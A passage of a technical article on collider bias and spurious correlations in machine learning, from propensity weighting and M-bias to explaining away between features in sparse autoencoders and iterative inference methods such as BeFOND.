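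Liu and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to mark the regions of each image that match the name of the broader category, such as "bird". Their method divides the representation into a part that follows these regions and a part that follows the rest, and it discards the second part when making predictions. It needs no background labels, and they designed it to work even if some combinations of bird and background never occur in training. However, it separates features by their location in the image, so it would probably not remove a nuisance such as lighting, which changes the pixels of the bird itself.

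*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds cases a trained network represents differently from others in their class. If most circles in the data are red and most stars are purple, the network may place a purple circle closer to the average star than to the average circle. The method splits each class into typical and untypical cases, averages the two groups with equal weight, and learns a simple transformation that moves every case towards its class's average. Across five image and text tasks, accuracy in the worst group was on average 20 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

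The proof requires the spurious feature's scale to be at least about 1.05 times that of the core feature if the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of cases, and at least about 2.2 times if it matches in 60%. A weak spurious feature can therefore go undetected. The proof also places the core and spurious features in separate coordinates, so it doesn't cover cases where the two are mixed.

### Comparisons up to 2026

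Later comparisons of the many methods that use a recorded nuisance often leave out NuRD, as Kavak and colleagues' did in 2026. On Waterbirds, the nine methods they tested scored between 81.4% and 89.4%, compared with 73.0% for ordinary training and 90.8% for a network trained on unbiased data. NuRD's 83% can't be ranked against these figures because Kavak and colleagues tested on balanced data instead of reversed data and added errors to the labels.

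The benefit of such methods also depends on the strength of the association. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) trained models at several strengths and tested them on data with the association reversed. On altered handwritten digits, the methods did not substantially outperform ordinary training until more than 85% of the cases with the nuisance also had the label. At 95%, most of them raised the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by about 5 to 10 percentage points. The gains on chest X-rays were more variable. Three of Puli and colleagues' four experiments used an association of 90%, which is in the range where these methods help most.

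## Whether the learned representation is itself a collider

In the graphs so far, the collider was either the input or entry into the dataset, and the representation R was only something a network computed from the input. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, argue that such graphs describe how data arise but not how a network learns from them. In their graph of the learning process, R itself is a collider, and they argue that this is why the network relies on the nuisance.

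### A graph of the learning process

In the coloured-digits example, the core features F are the digit's shape, the nuisance Z is its colour and Y is the label. The graph has F ← X → Z because the network extracts both shape and colour from the image X, and F → Y because the shape determines the label. In the earlier graphs of how images arise, the arrows ran from the features to the image.

The association between colour Z and label Y could come from a hidden common cause U, which here would be the rule by which an experimenter pairs colours with labels (Z ← U → Y). Qin and colleagues reject this graph. In theirs, Z, Y and the shape F all point into the representation R, with an arrow from Y because supervised learning uses the true label to form the representation. They condition on R, which opens the path F ← X → Z → R ← Y. This links shape and label by a second route besides F → Y, so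 a model can't separate out how much of their association is due to the shape.

They argue against the common-cause graph with a proof and an experiment. In that graph, the only other route between shape and label is F ← X → Z ← U → Y, which the collider Z blocks. They prove that in this graph the core features have the same average relation to the label in every environment, and infer that a trained network should cope with a new environment. They then trained an ordinary network on digits where 90% of the zeros were red and 90% of the ones were green. Its accuracy fell sharply on digits without this association, so they concluded that the common-cause graph must be wrong.

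### What adjustment does in each graph

Adjusting for the nuisance here means comparing digits of the same colour and then averaging over the colours. Whether this helps depends on where Z is on the path.

| | Hidden common cause | Representation as collider |
|---|---|---|
| Path | F ← X → Z ← U → Y | F ← X → Z → R ← Y |
| Position of Z | collider | middle of a chain |
| Before adjusting for Z | blocked | open, because R is given |
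| After adjusting for Z | open | blocked |

A developer who picks the wrong graph and adjusts can therefore create the bias that the adjustment was meant to remove.

Even if the paper's graph is right, adjusting for Z is not enough. F and Y both point into R, so conditioning on R also opens the path F → R ← Y, and Z is not on that path. The back-door criterion, which the paper uses to justify the adjustment, also forbids conditioning on anything that F influences, and F influences R.

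*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) gives a medical example of what goes wrong when analysts condition on an effect of the treatment. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. When a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

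If we don't condition on R, both paths through it are blocked, and there is nothing to adjust for. Colour gives no information about the label once the shape is known, so averaging over colours leaves P(Y | F) unchanged. The adjustment formula that Qin and colleagues use doesn't contain R, so it doesn't correct any bias in their graph.

### The M-shaped graph

The common-cause graph is the M-structure described earlier, with the image and U at the top of the M and F, Z and Y at the bottom.

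Donald Rubin, who developed much of the modern theory of causal effects, was among those who advised adjusting for everything measured before treatment. Pearl's *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (2009) takes a counterexample from Rubin's account of the US tobacco litigation, which listed seat-belt use among the variables to adjust for. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease, but it reflects a person's attitudes to social norms, which may influence smoking, and to health, which may influence lung disease. If the two attitudes are independent, adjusting for seat-belt use links them, which creates a non-causal association between smoking and lung disease.

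The bias depends on the product of the four path coefficients a, b, c and d, where a and b are on the treatment's side. Ding and Miratrix show that if every variable has variance 1 and the treatment has no effect, adjusting for the collider gives an estimated effect of −abcd / (1 − (ab)²). This is −0.0016 when all four coefficients are 0.2, −0.008 when they are 0.3, and −0.32 when they are 0.7, which is close to the largest value they can all share.

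They also doubt that exact M-structures are common. Income and family background probably shape both kinds of attitude, so the unadjusted estimate would be biased too. If the two hidden causes have a correlation of 0.2 and the four coefficients are also 0.2, adjusting reduces the bias by about 29%. If the hidden causes are independent but the middle variable affects treatment and outcome, again with coefficients of 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it.

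Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the analysis but concluded that indiscriminate adjustment is likely to add appreciable bias. Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, agreed that the bias is likely to be large when the system is nearly deterministic, or when two hidden causes rise together but push the middle variable in opposite directions. They considered both situations unusual in the social sciences. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, examined a wider range of models and found some in which adjusting and not adjusting are equally harmful. According to Cinelli and colleagues, if the middle variable also influences the outcome, the graph alone isn't enough to determine which choice leaves less bias.

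Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, construct a nearly deterministic case with two hidden biased coins. The middle variable is 1 exactly when the coins differ. The treatment follows the first coin 90% of the time. The outcome is 1 in 90% of cases where the treatment and the second coin differ, and in 10% of the others. The average effect of the treatment is 0.16, and a comparison without adjustment gets this right. Adjusting for the middle variable gives 0.06. (The paper prints both figures with a minus sign, but its probabilities make them positive.)

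The reassurance from the social sciences may not apply to machine learning, where one variable often nearly determines another. In the coloured digits, the colour follows the label 90% of the time by design, and a trained network usually computes its representation from the image without adding noise.

The dispute is about estimating causal effects. Pearl notes that someone who only wants to predict whether a person smokes should use the information about seat belts. A classifier should likewise use colour as long as the association between colour and label holds. Qin and colleagues want the causal effect of shape because they expect that association to change.

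### Does a label cause the representation of its own example?

The graph of the learning process depends on the arrow from Y to R, but after training the network's weights are fixed and R = r(X), so changing the label on a photograph from "cow" to "camel" doesn't change its representation. The network fails on new photographs, which have no recorded label when it processes them.

During training, every image and label affects the weights, which in turn affect the representation of every image. The influence of one label on its own example is usually small. In a linear regression with p coefficients and n examples, raising one label by 1 raises the model's prediction for that example by p/n on average, which is 0.001 for 10 coefficients and 10,000 examples. In a network large enough to memorise its training set, the increase can be close to 1. The arrow from label to representation may therefore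 matter for memorised training examples. But the label of a new image had no part in producing the weights, so conditioning on the weights can't link that label to that image's colour.

The word "label" can also mean the fact that an annotation records, such as which animal stood in front of the camera. That fact does cause the representation, because it shapes the image. This holds for any network, even an untrained one, so the causal link does not come from learning.

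In a simpler graph, the animal and the background both cause the image X, and X causes the representation R. R is then a descendant of a collider, so conditioning on it can link the two causes, even without an arrow from the annotation to R. The strength of the link depends on what information about X the function r keeps. The remedy that follows is the one behind nuisance-randomized distillation, which looks for a representation that leaves label and nuisance independent.

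### What the failure on biased digits shows

The failure of ordinary training isn't evidence against a common cause, because ordinary training fits P(Y | X) rather than isolating the core features. In the common-cause graph, the colour gives information about the label that the shape lacks.

In the standard version of the coloured digits, the shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Suppose the colour matches it 90% of the time. Colour alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for its label and shape alone gives 3 to 1 for its own, so when they disagree, the best predictor follows the colour. That predictor is right 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time if the association between colour and label reverses. This failure therefore follows from the common-cause graph, though Qin and colleagues take it as evidence against that graph. Their theorem covers a predictor that uses only F, and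 nothing in ordinary training produces one.

In their own experiment, accuracy was above 95% when training and test data had the same association, which suggests that the labels were clean. If so, shape alone would predict the label perfectly, and neither graph explains why a network would use colour instead. The more likely reason is that networks come to rely on whichever signal is easiest to learn, as Darlow and colleagues found for single marked pixels.

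We can distinguish the graphs from the data alone. In the collider graph, colour and label are independent given shape before conditioning on a representation. Guessing the label from colour could therefore be right at most 75% of the time, which is the accuracy of guessing from shape. But in the training environments, colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time. This association is in the data before any network is trained, so the representation can't be its source.

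### Propensity weighting and its results

Qin and colleagues base a training method on their graph. They weight each example by 1 / P(F | Z), where P(F | Z), known as a propensity score, is how common the example's core features F are among examples with the same nuisance Z. If 90% of red digits are 0s and the rest are 1s, a red 0 gets a weight of about 1.1 and a red 1 gets a weight of 10.

Photographs don't come with a record of F and Z, so the method estimates them. A Fourier transform splits each image into high frequencies (edges and fine detail) and low frequencies (broad areas of colour and brightness). The researchers assume that the high frequencies carry the core features and the low frequencies carry the nuisance. They compute a representation of each part and cluster the representations, with as many core clusters as there are labels. The propensity score is the share of a nuisance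 cluster's images that fall into a given core cluster. The method also adds training images that keep their own high frequencies but blend in low frequencies from another image.

They added this to two existing methods and tested the combinations on six benchmarks. One base method builds training batches in which label and nuisance are balanced. The other adds CORAL, a penalty that makes the averages and covariances of the representations similar across environments. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

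| | Balanced batches | With the new method | Balanced batches and CORAL | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 72.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Coloured digits, all environments | 60.1 ± 1.0 | 62.5 ± 2.5 | 66.6 ± 1.2 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| Coloured digits, association reversed | 37.6 ± 2.9 | 44.2 ± 7.2 | 57.2 ± 3.4 | 59.7 ± 4.5 |

The new method has the higher average in all twelve comparisons, each of which uses one base method on one benchmark, so it probably helps a little. But the ranges overlap on the coloured digits, the benchmark closest to the argument about the graph. With balanced batches alone, the result on the reversed environment is still worse than guessing.

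The weighting contributes little to this gain. When the researchers left out the blended images and kept the weights, accuracy averaged 67.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 67.3% for balanced batches alone. With CORAL the figures were 69.4% and 69.3%. The weights raised accuracy on the coloured digits (61.8% against 60.1%) but lowered it on photographs from wildlife cameras (46.2% against 48.0%).

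Qin and colleagues argue that adjusting for the nuisance should do harm under the common-cause graph, so an improvement contradicts that graph. But if the core clusters match the labels and the labels are equally common, weighting by 1 / P(F | Z) is the same as joint balancing. The weights of 1.1 and 10 have the same 1-to-9 ratio as balancing weights for the same data. Schrouff and colleagues showed that joint balancing can help when a hidden common cause links label and nuisance, so an improvement is compatible with the common-cause graph.

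A more direct test would be to learn the representation without labels, for example by training a network to reconstruct images, and then fit only the final layer to the labels. This removes the arrow from Y to R, so if the classifier still relied on colour, that arrow could not be the reason.

### The prompt as a collider

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) uses both a collider and a common cause, but for different stages of a language model's development. The model's task is to answer reasoning questions. The core features F are a question's logical structure, and the nuisance Z is its subject matter, such as smoking or alarm clocks. Both determine the wording of the prompt X, but only F determines the answer Y, so the graph is Z → X ← F → Y.

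In this account, the prompt is a collider in the pretraining data, and selection of the text makes subject and logic dependent given the prompt. A model trained on such text learns the link between subject and answer and applies it to new questions. The account represents this link as a hidden common cause of Z and Y.

The collider alone is not enough to support the first half of this account. They write P(Y | X) as a sum, over all subjects z and logical structures f, of P(Y | f) P(f | X) P(z | X, f), and attribute the bias to the last factor. But for any f, that factor sums to one over all subjects, so it drops out, and each logical structure is weighted only by its probability given the prompt. If the prompt states its logic completely, the subject can't change the correct answer. The subject does matter when the text leaves the logic unstated, just as the date mattered for McMilin's pronouns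 only while the sentence left the gender open.

Calling a trained model a hidden common cause is imprecise, because its weights are the same for every prompt, and something that never varies can't make two other things vary together. It would be more exact to say that the subject influences the model's answer directly, through the prompt.

Their experiments measure that influence with two sets of two-choice questions. PrOntoQA asks for deductions from a list of stated rules, and CLadder asks about cause and effect in small causal graphs. Each has a version with familiar content, one with events swapped or altered so that they contradict common sense, and one with random strings such as "xvua" in place of names. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 83.5% of the familiar questions, 78.0% of those with random strings and 61.3% of those that contradict common sense. Asking it to reason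 step by step raised the last figure to 74.0%. On CLadder, GPT-4o scored about 56% on all three versions when it answered directly. These scores show no effect of the subject, but they are so close to the 50% expected from guessing that there was little room for one.

Gui and Ji's remedy is to replace the events in a question with letters. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three worked examples, replaces each event with a placeholder, and the method then assigns each placeholder a random capital letter. Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on questions converted this way, and converted the test questions too. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model writes out its reasoning, in the order familiar, contrary, random strings.

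| Fine-tuning data | PrOntoQA | CLadder |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, original wording | 99.5, 70.8, 79.0 | 68.0, 68.9, 62.7 |
| 100 questions, letters | 87.5, 82.5, 81.0 | 76.0, 78.0, 69.4 |
| 90% of the questions, original wording | 100, 74.0, 83.8 | 95.4, 95.7, 88.1 |
| 90% of the questions, letters | 99.5, 93.0, 96.8 | 93.1, 94.6, 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, the original wording gives nearly perfect scores on familiar questions and much lower ones on contrary questions, even with 90% of the data. Using letters instead closes most of that gap. It lowers scores on familiar questions by 12 points with only 100 examples, and by almost nothing with the larger set. On CLadder, letters help when data are scarce but make little difference with the larger set.

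The random assignment of letters also matters. When the researchers assigned letters in alphabetical order instead, accuracy rose quickly early in training but ended up significantly lower, which they attribute to new spurious correlations with the letters.

Replacing names with letters removes the link between subject and answer, whether that link came from selected text, a common cause or facts about the world. The gains show that the models were using the subject, but not how the link arose. The method also depends on another model to identify the events correctly, and Gui and Ji warn that it may remove context that a question needs. For example, if a doctor asks whether a symptom suggests a disease, the names of both are part of the evidence.

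## Why independent features become dependent once an activation is observed

Conditioning on a common effect does harm when a model uses the resulting dependence to predict a label and the dependence later changes. But the dependence is part of the correct answer when the question is which causes produced an observed effect, such as whether rain or a sprinkler wet the lawn.

Researchers who interpret the internal states of neural networks ask this kind of question. Each layer of a language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Many researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each property the network detects. These properties are called features, and examples include that the text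 is French or that a word names a city.

If the hypothesis holds, all the active features contribute to the same activation. The graph is z₁ → x ← z₂, where x is now the activation and z₁ and z₂ are features instead of nuisances. The activation is a collider, so two features that occur independently in text become dependent once we know x.

### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Researchers often look for far more features than an activation has entries, up to 524,288 in Gemma-2-2B. That many directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. A method can still recover the features if only a few are active at a time. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) estimates that about 920 entries are enough to recover 100 active features out of a million. A method that can only take weighted sums of the entries would need about 20,000.

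Sparse coding solves a separate problem for each activation. Given a dictionary D, a matrix with one column for each feature's direction, it looks for the feature strengths h that minimize

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of h).

The first term is small if the features add up to the activation, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, starts with all strengths at zero. At each step, it computes the part of the activation that the current features don't explain, raises the strengths of features that point in that direction, and sets small strengths to zero. To also learn the dictionary, researchers alternate between finding the strengths for many activations and adjusting the feature directions to fit those activations.

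A sparse autoencoder replaces the repeated steps of sparse coding with a single pass. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant for each feature and sets low results to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as Dh, and training adjusts both parts together. The encoder is much faster, but its solution may differ from the best sparse one. This difference is called the amortisation gap.

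Overlapping directions are one source of this gap. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, and an activation contains the first at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. The activation's dot products with the two directions are 2.5 and 2, because each includes half of the other feature's strength. An encoder can subtract a constant from each dot product, but the right amount to subtract depends on how strong the other feature is in that activation. FISTA adjusts both strengths together and, with a small λ, comes close to 2 and 1. Matching pursuit finds the strongest feature, subtracts it and repeats the process on what remains. It gives 2.5 and 0.75 because it never revises its first estimate.

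### Two on/off features

The competition between overlapping features follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose two independent features are each on (1) or off (0), with prior probabilities π₁ and π₂. Each adds its direction to the activation when it is on, and every entry also has independent normal noise with variance 1:

x = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + noise.

The logarithm of the probability density of x is −½‖x − z₁φ₁ − z₂φ₂‖² plus a constant. Taking its value at z₁ = 1, subtracting its value at z₁ = 0 and adding the prior log-odds gives

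log-odds of feature 1 given x and z₂ = log(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) + φ₁·x − ½‖φ₁‖² − (φ₁·φ₂) z₂.

The term φ₁·x measures how well the activation matches the direction of feature 1. The last term subtracts the part of this match that feature 2 accounts for. The odds ratio between the two features given x is therefore e^(−φ₁·φ₂), whatever x is. If the directions are at right angles, the odds ratio is 1 and the features stay independent. If they overlap, the presence of one feature makes the other less likely. If they point in partly opposite directions, it makes the other more likely, because each feature cancels some of the other's effect on the activation.

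Suppose each feature is on in 10% of cases, both directions have length 3 and the angle between them is 60°, so that φ₁·φ₂ = 4.5. If the activation lies halfway between the two directions, at (φ₁ + φ₂)/2, each feature has a 34% chance of being on. Learning that feature 2 is off raises the chance for feature 1 to 51%, while learning that feature 2 is on lowers it to about 1%.

The effect depends on how strong the features are compared with the noise. If both directions were half as long, the odds ratio would be 0.32 instead of 0.011.

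### Why a single projection of the activation is not enough

In practice nobody knows z₂, so an encoder has to infer both features from x. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove that a standard sparse autoencoder can't do this exactly. Their Proposition 4.1 applies to the model above with any number of features. If a feature's direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to some other feature's direction, no function of a single weighted sum w·x + b gives the first feature's exact probability for every activation.

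The proof uses the direction in which changing the activation raises the log-odds of feature 1 fastest. For an encoder that computes w·x + b and then applies a function to it, this direction always lies along w. For the exact probability with two features, it is φ₁ − c·φ₂, where c is the amount by which finding that feature 1 is on would lower the probability of feature 2. c is close to zero if the activation already makes clear whether feature 2 is on, and larger if there is doubt. The direction therefore changes with the activation, and no fixed w can match it, except in two cases. If φ₁ and φ₂ are parallel, the direction can't change, and if they are at right angles, c is always zero.

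Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a lawn and a roof. Rain adds 2 to the wetness of the lawn and 3 to that of the roof, while a sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. The table covers two cases. The lawn's wetness is 2 in both, and the roof's is 1.5 in one, halfway between dry and wet, and 3 in the other. For each case, the table compares the exact probabilities with those from the best encoder that uses one weighted sum per feature and those from an iterative method described below.

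| Method | Rain, roof unclear | Sprinkler, roof unclear | Rain, roof wet | Sprinkler, roof wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Iterative method | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| One weighted sum | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The sprinkler doesn't wet the roof, but the roof's wetness is evidence about the sprinkler because it is evidence about rain. When it is clear whether it rained, a slightly wetter roof barely changes the probability that the sprinkler was on, but when it is unclear, the roof can matter more than the lawn. The single-sum encoder has to give the roof the same weight relative to the lawn in every case, so it uses a compromise. It underestimates the probability that the sprinkler was on when the roof leaves it unclear whether it rained, and overestimates it when the roof is wet.

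The proposition covers most sparse autoencoders in use, which differ mainly in the function they apply to the weighted sum. It doesn't cover Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k largest results, because whether a feature stays on depends on all the others.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, had already proved a related limit for activations without noise. They assume that there are more features than activation entries and that at least two features can be active at once. The encoder's result for feature 1 must equal that feature's strength when it is active alone and must not change when feature 2 is also active. The weights for feature 1 must therefore be at right angles to φ₂ and, by the same reasoning, to every other feature's direction. For example, an activation might have two entries and three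 features, no two with parallel directions. Only all-zero weights are then at right angles to both φ₂ and φ₃, so the encoder can't detect feature 1.

This worst-case result proves that an encoder must fail on some combinations, but the encoder may still recover most of those that occur in practice. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the result doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues suggest that extra encoder layers can help. They trained three kinds of encoder on activations from GPT-2, an early language model. A second language model described each feature, and another copy of that model used the description to predict which words would activate the feature. The median prediction score, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.6 for a sparse autoencoder, 0.83 for an autoencoder with an extra encoder layer, and about 0.6 for an iterative method. The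 two-layer encoder also works in one pass, so the limitation comes from using a single weighted sum per feature, not from the single pass. The iterative method's score is harder to interpret because the researchers had not tuned it for data on this scale. On small artificial problems, iterative sparse coding matched the true features more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder.

### Belief networks and variational autoencoders

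This difficulty was known before sparse autoencoders. In a belief network, layers of hidden on/off variables generate the data. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) argues that explaining away makes these variables hard to infer. It proposes a "complementary prior", which links the hidden variables in advance to exactly cancel the dependence that conditioning on the data creates.

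In the two-feature model, conditioning on x multiplies the prior odds ratio between the features by e^(−φ₁·φ₂). In the example with φ₁·φ₂ = 4.5, this factor is about 1/90, so the features would be independent given any activation if their prior odds ratio were 90. If each feature is on in 10% of cases, that ratio means that when one is on, the other is on about 73% of the time.

Variational autoencoders instead usually use an approximation. Their encoder computes a separate probability distribution for each hidden variable and treats the variables as independent given the input. An encoder with many layers can take account of all the evidence when computing each variable's probability, but the joint distribution is still wrong. In the halfway example, exactly one of the two features is on with probability 68%, and both are on with probability 0.4%. If we kept the correct 34% for each feature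 but treated them as independent, these figures would be 45% and 12%.

Vafaii and colleagues' iterative method makes the same approximation, and they acknowledge that it can't represent all the dependencies between overlapping features. This is why it gives rain and the sprinkler a probability of 0.23 each when the roof is unclear, instead of 0.29.

### Restoring the competition

Vafaii and colleagues call their method BeFOND. It has a dictionary but no trained encoder. To infer the features behind an activation, it does the following:

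- It starts each feature at its prior probability.
- It updates the log-odds of each feature with the formula for two on/off features, extended to all the other features and using their current probabilities in place of their unknown values.
- It repeats the update, so that a feature that becomes more probable lowers the log-odds of those that overlap with it.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that this procedure ends up closer to the exact probabilities, on average, than any encoder with one weighted sum per feature, if overlaps are not too large. For two features, the dot product of their directions must lie between −4 and 4. Outside that range, the procedure may have several end points, one for each competing explanation. The proof also assumes a fixed prior, but in the synthetic experiments the method replaced the prior with its latest estimate after each step.

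BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. In ordinary training, a feature's direction is updated in proportion to how often the feature is on, so a feature that is on in 1 of 1,000 activations learns a hundred times more slowly than one that is on in 1 of 10. BeFOND's learning rule largely removes this difference, so its results reflect both changes unless an experiment separates them.

Vafaii and colleagues first tested it on artificial activations with 768 entries, built from 16,384 known features. The table shows how closely the learned directions match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column is for one-pass autoencoders with extra measures against features that never activate. Its figures come from a single training run, while the others are averages over three runs.

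| Method | Inference | Match | Match with extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | iterative | 0.90 | |
| Matching pursuit | one feature at a time | 0.81 | |
| Mean-field with standard training | iterative | 0.78 | |
| ReLU | one pass | 0.65 | |
| Matryoshka | one pass | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | one pass | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU | one pass | 0.48 | 0.86 |

BeFOND ranks first, but the extra measures close most of the gap for the one-pass methods. All three improved versions do about as well as, or better than, the other two methods in the table that don't work in one pass. Much of the one-pass methods' poor performance therefore came from features that never activated rather than from a lack of competition.

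Vafaii and colleagues also tested the effect of competition between features. They reduced the number of entries to 256, which makes the true directions overlap more, and trained BeFOND with and without the terms that link one feature to another. The match was 0.28 without these terms, 0.28 with only the terms by which features reinforce one another, and 0.69 with only the terms by which features suppress one another. This is the strongest evidence that explaining away matters for learning features, though each version was trained only once.

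### Results on Gemma-2-2B

No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Vafaii and colleagues used two indirect tests on Gemma-2-2B. In the first, a simple classifier uses the strength of a single feature to answer a yes-or-no question about the text. They averaged its accuracy over 113 tasks. With 524,288 features, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope, a set of published autoencoders, after training on about 6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. After 50 million tokens, BeFOND's accuracy was 78.9%, while Gemma Scope's was 77.4%.

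This comparison overstates what the competition contributes. Two one-pass autoencoders that Vafaii and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens also scored 77.3% and 77.4%, so Gemma Scope's billions of additional training tokens gave it no advantage on this test. Gemma Scope also used activations with different preprocessing. When the classifier could use five features instead of one, the methods differed less.

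The second test, RAVEL, measures whether changing a few features can alter one attribute that the model represents, such as the country a city is in, without altering the others. BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.756 for Gemma Scope and 0.748 for the better of the two one-pass autoencoders. This gain is larger than the one on the first test, and it generally grew with more inference steps, while accuracy on the first test peaked after only a few.

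Iterative inference alone was not enough. A second iterative method, whose dictionary was trained with a standard optimizer, scored 75.1% and 0.685 on the two tests, worse than the one-pass autoencoders on both. Vafaii and colleagues also cite tests by David Chanin, in which matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations more accurately than one-pass autoencoders but were worse at detecting concepts. BeFOND currently takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK autoencoder.

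### Better inference with a poor dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether replacing a trained autoencoder's encoder improves it. They generated activations from known features and random directions, trained several autoencoders, and then replaced each encoder with FISTA, keeping the dictionary fixed. They measured the correlation between recovered and true feature strengths, so their figures aren't comparable with the match scores above.

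With the true dictionary, FISTA's correlation stayed at 0.83 or higher for up to 10,000 features, even on combinations of features that never occurred in training. With the autoencoders' dictionaries, the correlation was about 0.15 to 0.4, roughly what the original encoders achieved. With a dictionary that FISTA had helped to learn, the correlation was about 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. Many of the autoencoders' directions were wrong, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary, rather than the inference, limits performance.

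Two of their results qualify this. Top-K autoencoders learned good dictionaries on small problems, with a correlation of about 0.87. In an appendix, FISTA consistently improved on the original encoders, especially for new combinations of features, but it did not come close to closing the gap.

Better inference can't make up for a poor dictionary, because both φ₁·x and φ₁·φ₂ in the log-odds formula depend on the dictionary's directions. If the directions are wrong, the method uses the wrong evidence and subtracts the wrong overlaps. But inference also affects which directions the dictionary learns during training. In the example with strengths 2 and 1, an encoder that outputs 2.5 and 2 makes the reconstructed activation too large, and training can reduce this error by turning the directions away from the true ones.

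The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the inference after training, when the directions were already fixed. Vafaii and colleagues removed the competition during training, and the learned directions got much worse. They cite the result on fixed dictionaries to explain why they changed the learning rule as well as the inference. David Klindt worked on both papers and on O'Neill and colleagues' proof.

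Results differ at large scale. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA to learn the dictionary too, it failed on large problems. With 5,000 features, neither it nor the autoencoders found the right directions, but BeFOND recovered most of 16,384 features. One likely reason is that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used only 5,000 training examples in these comparisons, while BeFOND learned from about 180 million.

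They also tested their approach on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features and eight text classification tasks. Classifiers that used strengths from FISTA and its own dictionary averaged 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a Top-K autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. The gain over the raw activations is small, and none of the tasks tests new combinations of features.

### Features that are not independent to begin with

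The derivations above all assume that features are independent before the activation is observed. In real text, a feature for dogs and a feature for animals would usually be active together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that the amortisation gap is largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy. A method that assumes independence can also make the opposite error and explain away too much. In the two-feature example, if the prior odds ratio were 90, the features would be independent given the activation, but the method would still treat each as strong evidence against the other.

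BeFOND also makes this assumption. Its artificial test data included features that tended to occur together, and it still recovered them well. Vafaii and colleagues nevertheless propose that future work add pairwise links between features to the approximate distribution of the features given the activation, not to the prior.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, criticize a different independence assumption, one about neighbouring activations. A vision model divides an image into small patches and computes an activation for each. Sparse autoencoders treat each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change the training objective. But if one patch shows grass, the next one probably does too. They found that a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the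 same image. They argue that because the objective does not account for this, an autoencoder can split one object among several features or leave holes in the area a feature covers.

Their proposal changes the prior, the first term in the log-odds formula, so that the chance of a feature being on in a patch depends on the neighbouring patches. Their method splits each feature's strength into two parts. Training penalizes the first part when it differs between neighbours and the second part, which is for edges and small objects, when it is the same.

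Their method recovered the known concepts better than ordinary autoencoders did in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, its features matched recognizable regions such as grass or a staircase more closely, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, mainly in fine detail. The method improves on ordinary autoencoders by using information from other activations, so it could be combined with better inference within each activation.
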